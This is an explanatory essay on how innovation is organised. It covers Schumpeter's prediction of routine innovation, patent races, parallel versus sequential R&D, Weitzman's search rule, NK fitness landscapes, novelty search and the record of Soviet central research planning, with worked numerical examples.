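Most of Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge would not apply to such an agent. But he thought that much of what people know is an ability to notice opportunities, which they could not report to a government office, so the agent would have to acquire that ability as well as the records. It would also lack facts that do not exist yet. Nelson and Winter stressed that a firm usually cannot predict an innovation's consequences closely until it has some experience of operating it. The agent would therefore still have to experiment, but it could run the experiments itself, without rival firms.

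The argument from differing judgments would weaken least. Even an agent that knew everything people now know might not know what will work, and reasonable people can weigh inconclusive evidence differently. An agent with one way of weighing evidence would produce only one ranking of the candidates. It could deliberately fund some that it ranked low, but if it had misunderstood what success would look like, it might reject the right one even after trying it. There would be no room for disagreement only if the agent knew in advance what would work, as in Hayek's concession.

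### Schumpeter's prediction of routine innovation

Schumpeter expected something like this to happen without any all-knowing agent. In 1942 he wrote that "innovation itself is being reduced to routine". Teams of trained specialists were increasingly producing what was required and making it work predictably. People could calculate many things that had once needed a flash of genius. The public had also grown used to new products and no longer resisted them simply for being new, although he expected businesses to keep fighting innovations that threatened them.

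He compared the entrepreneur with the military commander. Napoleon's presence on the battlefield mattered, but specialized office work was turning modern generals into office workers who were sometimes easy to replace. He expected the same in business, where giant firms would displace small ones and then the entrepreneur. Capitalism's own success would then make it superfluous, and socialism could take over the administration. This is an early version of the case for deliberate optimization, in which better prediction removes the need for people who gamble on their own judgment.

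The economist Richard Langlois (2026) shows that Schumpeter predicted the entrepreneur's declining importance before he could have observed the research laboratories of large American companies, which are popularly said to have changed his mind. *The Theory of Economic Development* already contains the argument that the entrepreneur matters less as calculation becomes quicker and more reliable, along with the comparison to the military commander. Its English text translates a 1926 edition, and Schumpeter had sketched the idea in an essay a few years earlier. He drew the prediction from a general theory that life was becoming more rational.

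He was partly right about the teams. Trained specialists now do most industrial research, and in some fields they have produced improvements nearly on schedule. For decades, chipmakers planned smaller transistors years ahead and mostly produced them as planned. Drug companies employ equally well-trained teams, but most of the drugs they test in people never reach the market.

The entrepreneur did not become obsolete. Apple, Amazon and Google all began as small new firms decades after Schumpeter wrote. Langlois grants that corporate laboratories have produced many important ideas but credits them with only a few innovations. Large organizations also did not keep advancing as Schumpeter expected. The American Interest's *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy (1942)* (2007) describes twentieth-century economic history as the rise and partial fall of large-scale, centralized production. William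 Kingston (2024) concludes in *Schumpeter's vision* that Schumpeter was right about the decay of capitalism but wrong that socialism would replace it.

Langlois thinks that Schumpeter confused scientific knowledge with the local knowledge that Hayek described. In one of Schumpeter's examples, doctors did almost nothing to isolate people with measles or smallpox until the end of the eighteenth century. Long experience had not corrected the mistake, but science eventually did. Langlois agrees that science can replace custom in such cases, but says that Schumpeter generalized too far from them. A manufacturer cannot learn from germ theory what customers will want, or which existing technologies would be worth combining. Langlois also says that Schumpeter may have meant the march into socialism partly as satire.

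If Langlois is right, Schumpeter's prediction failed because people in the twentieth century could calculate too few things. That counts against Schumpeter's timetable, but it doesn't show that people could never predict well enough.

### Duplicated effort and patent races

Rivals often pay for the same work several times. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, and each laboratory that tries for it spends $10 million and has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. If several succeed, one of them gets the patent by luck. A laboratory will enter as long as its average winnings cover its costs. With n laboratories these winnings, in millions of dollars, are

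100 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) / n,

which is 11.1 for nine laboratories and just under 10 for ten. So nine enter and spend $90 million between them.

If the invention is worth $100 million to society as well, a planner would stop at three laboratories, because a fourth would cost $10 million and add only $6.25 million of expected value. Three laboratories together have an 87.5 per cent chance of success. The other six cost $60 million and raise this to 99.8 per cent, a gain worth about $12 million, so most of the spending in this example is wasted.

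The result depends on what the invention is worth to everyone else. If it is worth $1 billion to society, the planner would want six laboratories, only three fewer than the race attracts. The result also depends on the attempts being independent. If all nine laboratories shared an error, funding the last six would achieve even less. Langlois began with formal models of research and development like Glenn Loury's from 1979, but gave them up because he thought they explained little about how technology changes. Such models are still useful for showing that private rewards can attract too many attempts at one target, even if they don't fully explain how people choose the target.

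### Luck and market power

Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand. The usual approximation for the chance of lasting N tosses, √(2/πN), gives somewhat lower figures of about 80 and 8. A firm's survival for a century is therefore not evidence of skill unless one also knows how many firms started and what risks they took.

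Luck distorts the selection of products less than the selection of people, because a drug discovered by accident still works. Luck becomes a problem when firms copy a successful competitor, because they have to guess which of its habits made it successful and may adopt ones that had nothing to do with it. Schumpeter, who compared business to poker rather than roulette, accepted that rewards are out of proportion to ability but believed that able people usually rise, which is hard to establish by studying only the survivors.

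Market power raises a different problem, because a dominant firm can survive by blocking better rivals. Schumpeter acknowledged that companies sometimes buy patents in order not to use them. But he defended many restrictions on competition, arguing that few people would invest in something new if others could copy it at once. He compared patents and temporary secrecy to brakes, which allow a car to go faster. He also observed that living standards had risen quickly in the age of big business, and that the most conspicuous progress came from large concerns. This suggests that size helps firms innovate, but these firms may instead have grown large because they innovated earlier.

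Schumpeter thought that even a firm alone in its market would behave much of the time as if it had competitors, because something new might destroy it. This threat works only if newcomers can raise money and reach customers. Hayek was more critical of private power. He said that when people think they have found a better or cheaper product that nobody is selling, they generally discover that the state or a powerful private interest has blocked it.

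## When does it pay to run several attempts at once?

The planner in the patent race would fund three laboratories at $10 million each, for an 87.5 per cent chance of getting the invention. She could instead fund them one at a time and stop at the first success. This would give her the same chance and cost only $17.5 million on average, but she might have to wait three times as long. Richard Nelson studied this choice at RAND in the late 1950s, long before his book with Sidney Winter, as part of work on how the United States Air Force should develop new equipment.

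### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist F. M. Scherer (2011) reviews Nelson's 1961 example of developing a new fighter plane. Several designs look equally promising. Building and flying a prototype of any one costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the tests show that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, the design is poor. It will still work in the end, but needs another $100 million and 50 months.

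With one prototype, the average cost in millions of dollars and the average time in months are

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58.

If the Air Force builds two prototypes at once, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chance of at least one good design is 0.64. It develops only one of them further. The averages become

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88

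20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8.

So two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one. The extra prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design by 0.24. Since a good design saves $50 million in later development, the extra prototype saves $12 million on average. A third prototype would save only another $7.2 million, which is less than it costs, but it would also save 4.3 months. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved, and at that price three prototypes are best.

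If each prototype cost more than $12 million, the second would no longer pay for itself unless the cost of delay were counted. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, therefore recommended parallel projects for the early, cheaper stages of development, when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance and was very unsure which design was best. Chemical companies have worked similarly. Scherer notes that DuPont made 81 polyamide compounds in 1934 in the search that led to nylon, but carried only five into further experiments.

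### Trying one design after another

Nelson compared building several prototypes at once with building only one. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, pointed out that the Air Force could also build them in turn. It would build one, develop it if it is good, and otherwise drop it and build another. If it allows itself three prototypes and develops the third whatever the tests show, it builds 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 prototypes on average. Its chance of finding a good design is 0.784, the same as with three prototypes at once. The average cost is

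10 × 1.96 + 0.784 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = 80.4.

This is about $10 million less than building three at once, and all of the saving comes from prototypes the Air Force never has to build. But the project now takes 40 months if the first design is good, 60 if the second is, 80 if the third is, and 110 if none is. The average is 65.7 months.

| Plan | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) |
|---|---|---|
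| One prototype | 90 | 58 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| Up to two in turn | 84 | 62.8 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| Up to four in turn | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| Two at once, then two more if both are poor | 83.7 | 51.1 |

Parallel search mainly saves time, but it costs more than sequential search. Building two designs at once costs $7.6 million more than trying up to three in turn and saves almost 15 months, or about $510,000 for each month saved. That would be worthwhile for the Air Force in Nelson's analysis, which valued a month at $1 million, but it might not be for a university laboratory with no deadline.

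The two methods also combine well. If the Air Force builds two prototypes and orders another pair only when both are poor, it spends $4.3 million less on average than if it settled for a poor design after the first pair, and it loses about nine days. Scherer found something similar when he calculated the most profitable schedules for long shots. In one case, each trial cost $1,000 and had a 1 per cent chance of success, and success was worth $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials had to run in the first year, the best number was 108, which gave a 66 per cent chance of success. If they could run over two years, the best plan was 87 trials in the first year and another 87 only if those failed. This raised the chance of success to 83 per cent and was much more profitable, although the project took 1.4 years on average. Allowing a third or fourth year added little.

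### What shifts the balance

Scherer objected to how Nelson calculated the loss from delay. A finished project usually produces benefits for years, so people who finish late lose the benefits it would have produced in the meantime. The more valuable those benefits are, the more attempts should run at once.

Vaccines in a pandemic are an extreme case. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) estimated that each month of COVID-19 killed about 300,000 people and reduced output by about $500 billion. Companies normally wait until a vaccine has passed its trials before they build factories. Ahuja and colleagues recommended that governments pay for factories for many candidates while the trials were still running, even though some of the factories would be useless. They estimated that this capacity would have let the world finish vaccinating in October 2021, rather than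 in June 2022 as they then expected, a gain worth $1.14 trillion. In their model, each candidate had a fairly low chance of success. More succeeded than the model implied, so fewer candidates might have been enough, but nobody could have counted on that in the summer of 2020.

The chance that a single attempt succeeds has a less obvious effect. In Scherer's 1966 model, it pays to add an Nth attempt as long as

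qᴺ⁻¹ (1 − q) B > M,

where q is the chance that any one attempt fails, B is the value of a success and M is the cost of an attempt. The left-hand side is the chance that all the earlier attempts fail and this one succeeds, times what success is worth. With B at $100 million and M at $10 million, as in the patent race, the planner would fund one laboratory if each had a 90 per cent chance, three at 50 per cent and four at 20 per cent. Below 10 per cent she would fund none, because even the first would cost more than it could be expected to bring in. So long odds favour more attempts only up to a point.

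Testing candidates in parallel saves time but usually takes more tests. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out the best way to divide a list of candidates into batches when exactly one is right and a test identifies it for certain. Suppose the chemist knows that one of her 100 compounds is the cure, and that the delay from each round of testing costs as much as a single test. Testing one at a time takes about 50 tests and 50 rounds on average, while testing everything at once takes 100 tests and one round. Either way, the total cost is equal to that of about 101 tests. Under their formula, she should start with a batch of about 14 and make each later batch slightly smaller. She would then need about 55 tests and 5 rounds on average, for a total cost equal to that of 60 tests.

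Batches should grow when tests become cheaper and shrink when results come back sooner. Loch and colleagues describe drug companies that went from making and testing perhaps five or ten compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands once automated chemistry made each one very cheap. In the car industry, computer simulation cut the wait for some test results to almost nothing, which makes it more attractive to run tests one at a time, using each result to design the next.

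Learning of this kind strengthens the case for building prototypes one at a time. Suppose the Air Force learns enough from a poor first prototype to raise the next one's chance of being good from 0.4 to 0.6. The average cost of trying up to two in turn falls from $84 million to $78 million, and the average time from 62.8 to 59.2 months. Building two at once costs as much as before, because the designers commit to both before they learn anything. The advantage of going in turn depends on how informative a failure is. Loch and colleagues found that unreliable tests make parallel testing more attractive, because designers learn less from each result before starting the next test.

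Teams that work at the same time can also learn from each other, and may share equipment that none of them could afford alone. Scherer accepted that this might sometimes make parallel work cheaper, but he thought that ideas usually pass more effectively from earlier projects to later ones. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compares parallel and sequential work using AI agents that do research and write papers. Three groups of agents working in parallel produced 120 papers and reached 79.8 per cent accuracy on their task, while a single sequence of 40 papers reached 78.2 per cent. The parallel groups reached each level of accuracy sooner but spent more in total, and they sometimes duplicated one another's experiments before they could read the results.

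### When a few successes are worth far more than the rest

Once the fighter has one good design, a second adds nothing. Many inventions are different because their value varies enormously. In the samples that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of total profits.

To see how this affects the number of attempts, Scherer simulated throwing darts at 40 different boards, each with 100 cells. Each cell contained a payoff from a very uneven distribution with a median of $1,000. The best cell on a board was worth $334,532 on average. Each throw cost a fixed amount, landed on a random cell, and earned nothing if an earlier throw had already hit that cell.

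At $6,000 a throw, only about 22 of the 100 cells pay enough to cover the cost. A player with perfect aim would hit those and stop. A player throwing at random would lose money on nearly four throws in five, but making 50 throws gave the best average result, a profit of about $150,000, because a few hit very large payoffs. When throws cost $4,000 or less, the best number was at least 100, the most Scherer tried. At $8,000, 20 throws did better than 40.

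The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact numbers. With payoffs this uneven, a few lucky hits can change the average over 40 boards. At $6,000 a throw, for instance, profits also had a smaller peak at 20 throws, which has no obvious explanation except luck. Scherer concluded only that when throws cost almost as much as they bring in, the best number is between 15 and 40.

Uneven payoffs also weaken the case for stopping at the first success, which is how sequential search saves money. If the first drug that works earns $2,000 and another might earn $300,000, the search should probably continue.

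Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani examined 9,661 software contests in *Incentives and problem uncertainty in innovation contests* (2011). Extra competitors made everyone try less hard, but they also made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more on the more predictable problems. On the most uncertain ones, the greater chance of an exceptional solution outweighed the loss of effort, so adding competitors improved the overall result.

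### Weitzman's rule for what to try first

All of Nelson's designs looked equally promising, so it didn't matter which prototype came first. Usually the options differ, and anyone who tries them one at a time has to choose an order. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1979) found the best order for a searcher who can try any number of options but will use only the best one.

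For each option, the searcher works out a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would make her indifferent between trying the option and skipping it. She tries the options in descending order of reservation price and stops when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every untried option.

In Weitzman's example, a company can research two ways of making a product more cheaply. In a version without his delays and interest, research on the alpha process costs $15 million and will reveal a saving of either $100 million or $55 million, with equal probability. Research on the omega process costs $20 million and will reveal a saving of $240 million with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. If the company could investigate only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth $62.5 million on average after the cost of research, against $28 million for omega.

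But if the company can investigate both, it should start with omega. Alpha's reservation price is $70 million, because a company that already had a saving of that size would have a one-in-two chance of gaining another $30 million, just enough to cover the $15 million cost of investigating. Omega's is $140 million, because a one-in-five chance of gaining another $100 million just covers its $20 million cost. Starting with omega is worth $78 million on average, and starting with alpha $75 million. Omega is the better start because one time in five the company can then skip alpha and save $15 million, whereas if it starts with alpha it will investigate omega whatever it finds.

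Under the rule, the searcher should therefore try long shots early if their prizes are large enough, since success would end the search. A bad outcome matters less, because she can still fall back on another option. If every option offers the same prize, she should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar.

Weitzman's rule requires the searcher to know every option, what each costs to try, and the probability of each reward it might bring. The rewards must also be independent, so that trying one option reveals nothing about the others. She must try one option at a time and always be able to go back to an earlier find. Weitzman thought his rule could still be a rough guide when these conditions fail, but he warned that it "does not readily generalize".

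Later work supports him. *A $1/2$-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which the rule chooses the wrong order because one option expires while the searcher is trying another. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) covers options that people try in batches, such as several answers from a language model to the same question. Suppose each batch costs 10 to set up, plus 1 per option. One option pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another always pays 9. Each would lose money on its own. Together they bring in 18.1 on average and cost 12, because the searcher can take the 9 when the other option pays nothing. Someone who ranked the options separately could easily miss this pair.

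Knowing the probabilities is the most demanding condition. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) considers a searcher who knows what each box costs to open but not the odds of finding a prize, and who wants to minimize her greatest possible regret. Adding boxes can make her less likely to start. If there are enough boxes and they all cost about the same, she almost never opens any, even if a prize is certain to be there in the worst case she considers, because she doesn't know where to look. A searcher with definite odds could ignore the extra boxes. The result depends on how much she minds regret, but it shows that Weitzman's rule depends heavily on knowing the probabilities.

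### What the models take as given

Nelson and Scherer also assume a list of options, each with a probability, but a searcher under deep uncertainty has neither. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), Burton Klein doubted that developers of military aircraft had them either. He argued that engineers who design a bridge mostly choose among known alternatives, whereas developers of a fighter have to find good alternatives as they go along.

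Klein, who also worked at RAND, examined six fighter projects. Four of the aircraft ended up with different engines from those originally planned, and three with different electronics. Five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Three ended up with quite different military roles, so the standard for judging them had also changed. Only one had both the technology and the role that its planners had intended. It would be hard to describe any of these projects as a simple choice between a $50 million design and a $100 million design.

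This weakens the numbers more than it weakens Nelson's advice. Klein argued that if a few early tests can greatly improve the estimates, a developer need not commit to whichever design looks cheapest at the start. Cheap prototypes are useful for the same reason, and they may also reveal options the developer had not considered.

The models also leave open who should own the attempts. Nelson concluded that people should be slow to condemn independent, competing efforts as wasteful. But the arithmetic would be the same if the Air Force paid for both prototypes, and Scherer says either a single organization or a market can pursue parallel paths. For example, the United States government by itself initially backed five methods of producing material for the atomic bomb.

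Ownership can still matter because it can change the probabilities. Nelson could multiply 0.6 by 0.6 only because he assumed the designs would turn out good or poor independently. Scherer observed that the approaches one organization runs at the same time tend to stay close to the ideas its leading experts favour. If two prototypes were bound to be good or poor together, they would cost $100 million on average and still take 58 months.

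## Why can aiming straight at a goal fail?

Nelson and Scherer treated each attempt as a fresh start. Designers more often take the best variant they have, change one thing, and keep the change if it brings them closer to the goal. Aiming straight at the goal in this way can end at a local optimum, a variant that no small change improves although a better one exists further away.

### Eight designs and two peaks

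Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They wanted to explain how antibodies improve during an immune response, but the arithmetic works for any design. The design in their example has three parts, each with two versions, 0 and 1. Each part's contribution depends on its own version and those of the other two, and the design's fitness is the average of the three contributions.

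| Design | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Fitness | Best single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | to 100 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | to 011 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 | to 110 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 | to 111 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 | none helps |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | to 100 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | to 100 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | none helps |

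A table like this is a fitness landscape, an image the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Designs that differ in one part are neighbours, and improving a design is like walking uphill.

Someone who starts with 011 can improve it only by moving to 111, which has a fitness of 0.70. The search stops there because any one change to 111 lowers its fitness. The best design, 100, is only two changes away, but both routes to it pass through a worse design first, either 110 at 0.63 or 101 at 0.40. A searcher who always takes the best next step gets stuck at 111 from three of the eight starting points and reaches 100 from the other five.

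The trap exists because the parts interact. Changing the third part of 111 makes that part work better but the other two work worse. Changing the second part as well then improves all three.

### Why interaction creates more peaks

The NK model generalizes the example to N parts, each affected by K others. With two versions of each part, a part's contribution depends on which of 2ᴷ⁺¹ combinations it finds itself in. The model gives each combination a random number between 0 and 1, and the fitness of a design is

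W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N.

If K is 0, each part has one version that is better whatever the others are. Every improvement then leads towards a single peak. If K is N − 1, as in the table, any change redraws every contribution, so a design's fitness is unrelated to that of its neighbours. A design is a local optimum if it is the best of a group of N + 1, consisting of itself and its N neighbours. The chance of that is 1/(N + 1), and there are 2ᴺ designs, so the expected number of local optima is

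2ᴺ / (N + 1).

This gives two local optima for three parts and about 3,855 for 16. In simulations with 16 parts, Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 26 local optima when K was 2, 184 when it was 4, 1,109 when it was 8 and 4,370 when it was 15. They could not explain why the last figure exceeded the predicted 3,855. They attributed the general trend to more interaction bringing more conflicting constraints, as when the third part of 111 could improve only at the expense of the others. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) describes proofs that, in some special cases, the number of local optima grows exponentially with N.

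Some interaction between parts can still be useful. With 96 parts, climbs that accepted improving changes at random ended at an average fitness of 0.66 when the parts were independent, 0.72 when each part depended on four others chosen at random, and only 0.58 when every part depended on all the others. Interaction makes some combinations unusually good, but it also makes them harder to reach.

*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applies a similar model to firms, whose products, pricing and staffing also affect one another. A firm's form at its founding has a lasting influence because it affects which peak the firm reaches. When the environment changes, firms with tightly connected parts often fail, and the survivors tend to be those that reorient successfully. Loosely connected firms can adapt piece by piece. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) point out that managers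 in such models can act with intention but know only the few options close to what they already do.

### Exploration and exploitation

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organization theorist James March gave another reason why firms stay on low peaks. He distinguished exploration, such as experimenting and looking for new possibilities, from exploitation, such as refining and using what an organization already does well. The two compete for the same money and attention, and exploitation usually brings returns sooner and more reliably. Practice also makes a familiar activity more rewarding, which encourages more practice. A firm can become so good at an inferior method that a better one, which it would do badly at first, no longer seems worth trying.

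March also simulated an organization of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. They gradually adopted the organization's official beliefs, which in turn moved towards the beliefs of the people who knew more. Eventually everyone agreed, whether or not they were right. The final beliefs were more accurate when people were slow to conform, because the organization could learn only from people who disagreed with it.

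When March let the facts in his model change occasionally, the official beliefs of an organization with a fixed membership eventually became no better than guesses. Giving each person a 10 per cent chance of being replaced each period prevented this, even though the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. The model probably exaggerates how far a real organization would drift, because nobody in it can check a belief against the world directly. But it shows how efficient learning can remove the differences in belief that make further learning possible.

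### Searching for novelty

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried removing the goal from selection. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method would favour networks whose robots finish closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. But their hard maze had dead ends near the exit, and a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. They call such a problem deceptive, because improving the score leads the search away from the solution.

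Their alternative, novelty search, works as follows:

1. Run each network and record its behaviour, which in the maze means where the robot finishes.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier networks that did something new at the time.
3. Calculate the network's novelty as its average distance from those k behaviours.
4. Let the most novel networks reproduce with random changes, and add any network above a threshold of novelty to the archive.
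5. Stop when a robot reaches the exit.

So the goal determines when the search ends, but not which networks reproduce. Lehman and Stanley also ran the same program with random selection for comparison. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Selection for closeness to the exit | Selection for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
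| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to solve the medium maze, while selection for closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports similar results on harder mazes. Selection for closeness never solved the two hardest, while novelty search solved one in 85 of 100 runs and the other in 48 of 100.

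Novelty search depends heavily on its setting. In the maze without outer walls, a robot could always finish somewhere new by leaving the maze and wandering off in a slightly different direction, and it learned little about corridors. The method also depends on a useful description of behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only how far the robot finished from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

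The results are also partly due to a bad score. Measuring the distance to the exit along the corridors would stop dead ends from scoring well, but that score would require a map of the maze. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. They suggest using it to find rough solutions and then using the objective to refine them.

### Stepping stones and MAP-Elites

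Novelty search solved the hard maze by keeping stepping stones, which are results that don't help with the goal now but later make it reachable. In the 1880s, Edison's staff noticed that a current could cross the vacuum inside a lamp to an extra electrode. This did not improve the lighting, so someone selecting only for better lamps would have had no reason to keep the result. But in 1904 John Ambrose Fleming used the effect to make a detector for radio signals, and early electronic computers used devices developed from his.

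In their later chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Stanley and Lehman argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score based on it helps in finding a way to reach it. Experiments with simulated robots are thin evidence for such a broad claim, and the historical evidence is mixed. The United States built the atomic bomb, an extremely ambitious goal, within a few years of deciding to. But scientists had discovered nuclear fission, which made the bomb possible, without looking for a weapon. Aiming straight at a goal may work well once the main discoveries and inventions it depends on exist.

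*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a method called MAP-Elites that keeps potential stepping stones while still selecting for performance. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and some features in which robots may differ, such as height and weight. The features define a grid, with one cell for short, light robots and another for tall, heavy ones, for example. The program fills some cells with random designs, then repeatedly picks a stored design at random and makes an altered copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own height and weight if that cell is empty or the copy is faster than the robot already there. A slow, heavy robot therefore stays in the grid until the program finds a faster one of similar height and weight.

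Mouret and Clune tested this on neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, even when they compared only the best network from each run. They traced the ancestry of four successful networks and found that the lineages often passed through many different cells. They called these experiments preliminary and planned to redo them. Several AI systems that evolve programs now keep similar archives.

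### No free lunch

No method of search is best for every problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for problems with a finite number of candidates and possible scores. A problem f assigns a score to each candidate. An algorithm a tests m different candidates, choosing each one in light of the earlier results, and obtains a list of scores d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, the theorem states that

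Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. So if performance depends only on the scores found, all algorithms have the same average performance over all problems.

Suppose there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. Any algorithm that tests two candidates will find a 1 in exactly six of the eight. Using the first result to choose the second candidate makes no difference, because that result doesn't help predict the other scores. Among the problems that fit it, each remaining candidate scores 1 in exactly half.

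In most real problems, you can learn something about a candidate from how similar ones performed. An engineer who has seen a beam hold a load can be confident that a slightly deeper beam of the same steel will hold it too. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all algorithms perform equally on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if reshuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. They say the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

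The theorem therefore doesn't show that knowledge is useless or that every method is equally good in practice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that knowing real problems have some structure is not enough. A searcher has to know what the structure is or happen to use a method that suits it.

Blind variation and deliberate optimization both struggle when similar designs have unrelated scores. This happens in the NK model when K = N − 1, meaning that each part's contribution depends on every other part. Changing the best design found so far is then no better than testing designs at random. Natural selection can improve on random search only where similar organisms tend to have similar fitness.

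### Options that are not on the list

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A roulette player faces risk, while a company deciding whether to launch the first product of its kind faces Knightian uncertainty, because it can describe success and failure but has no good basis for estimating the probability of either. Under deep uncertainty, people may not even be able to list all the possibilities.

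Someone who optimizes under risk multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. However carefully they calculate, they can't pick an option that isn't on their list, such as a tungsten filament when every candidate is carbon.

Blind variation can also be limited to options someone has already described. A program that randomly changes three parts will never add a fourth. Trials in the physical world are less restricted, because accidents can produce things nobody had described, such as the mould on Alexander Fleming's dish.

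### A planner can explore on purpose

A deliberate planner doesn't always have to take the next step that looks best. March notes that economists' models of rational search treat exploration as an investment, in which the searcher gives up some return now to learn about alternatives. People designed novelty search and MAP-Elites deliberately, and a single organization can run either.

In the landscape of eight designs, a planner could pick three starting designs at random and climb from each. The chance that she misses the best design is then (3/8)³, or about 5 per cent. She could also test two changes at once, which would take her from 111 straight to 100. With three parts there are only three pairs of changes to test, but with 100 parts there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so the number of tests grows quickly as she looks further ahead.

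A planner can also keep failures and buy options, paying a small amount now for the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. Suppose it costs the Air Force $1 million to preserve a rejected aircraft design, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a new engine will make the design worth $30 million. The option is worth $3 million on average. Under Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, the planner could not calculate that figure, but she would still know that she could lose no more than $1 million. She could also set money aside for ideas nobody has had yet, although she could not calculate how much.

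The mazes and landscapes are therefore evidence against greedy search, which always takes the step that looks best now, but not against planning in general. A planner who explores still has to decide which differences are worth keeping. If she sorts robots by height and weight, MAP-Elites will discard a slow robot with a new kind of joint whenever a faster robot of the same size already exists. It would keep the slow robot if she sorted by type of joint instead.

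## How have central and decentralized research systems performed?

Governments have often funded research into problems they chose. They can set the goal and leave the method to others, or fund several rival methods themselves, but people tend to call such research central because the state pays for it.

| Case | Who chose the goal? | Who chose the method? | How many methods at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
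| Soviet civilian industry | State planners | Mostly the ministries | Often one for a whole industry |
| Soviet rockets and military aircraft | Political and military leaders | Design bureaus, with the state's approval | Often several |
| American atomic bomb | The president and his advisers | Officials, from rival teams' proposals | Five at first |
| American fighter aircraft | The armed forces | Manufacturers and the armed forces | Several designs, which changed along the way |
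| American wartime research office | Scientists, guided by military needs | Scientists, universities and firms | Several in some programmes |
| American COVID-19 vaccines | The federal government | Companies | Three technologies, six vaccines |
| Chinese electric cars | The national government | Firms, many with local backing | Many |

Only Soviet civilian industry comes close to one planner choosing one goal and one method. Several of the best-known central successes funded rival methods.

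### Soviet civilian industry

Schroeder (1989), in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*, describes how Soviet central committees and industrial ministries planned new technology. They forecast which technologies would matter, chose which to introduce, assigned research to institutes and told factories what to build. Soviet spokesmen expected this system to outperform capitalism because planners could avoid duplicated work and spread good ideas freely.

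The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe fell further behind the major rich market economies. Their output per worker was about 56 per cent of the level in those economies in 1960 and about half in 1987. A British study of eight technologies in the 1970s found that the gap had not narrowed substantially overall and had clearly widened in computers, electronics and advanced chemicals. The Soviet Union spent a large share of its income on research, so lack of effort doesn't explain why it fell behind.

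In *Innovation and Dynamism*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai made the more sweeping claim that every revolutionary new civilian product came from the capitalist system, and that socialism produced new military products at most. Two Soviet innovations are possible exceptions. The Soviet Union opened the world's first large-scale synthetic rubber plant during its first five-year plan. Soviet engineers also developed surgical staplers, though an American company later made them common in hospitals around the world.

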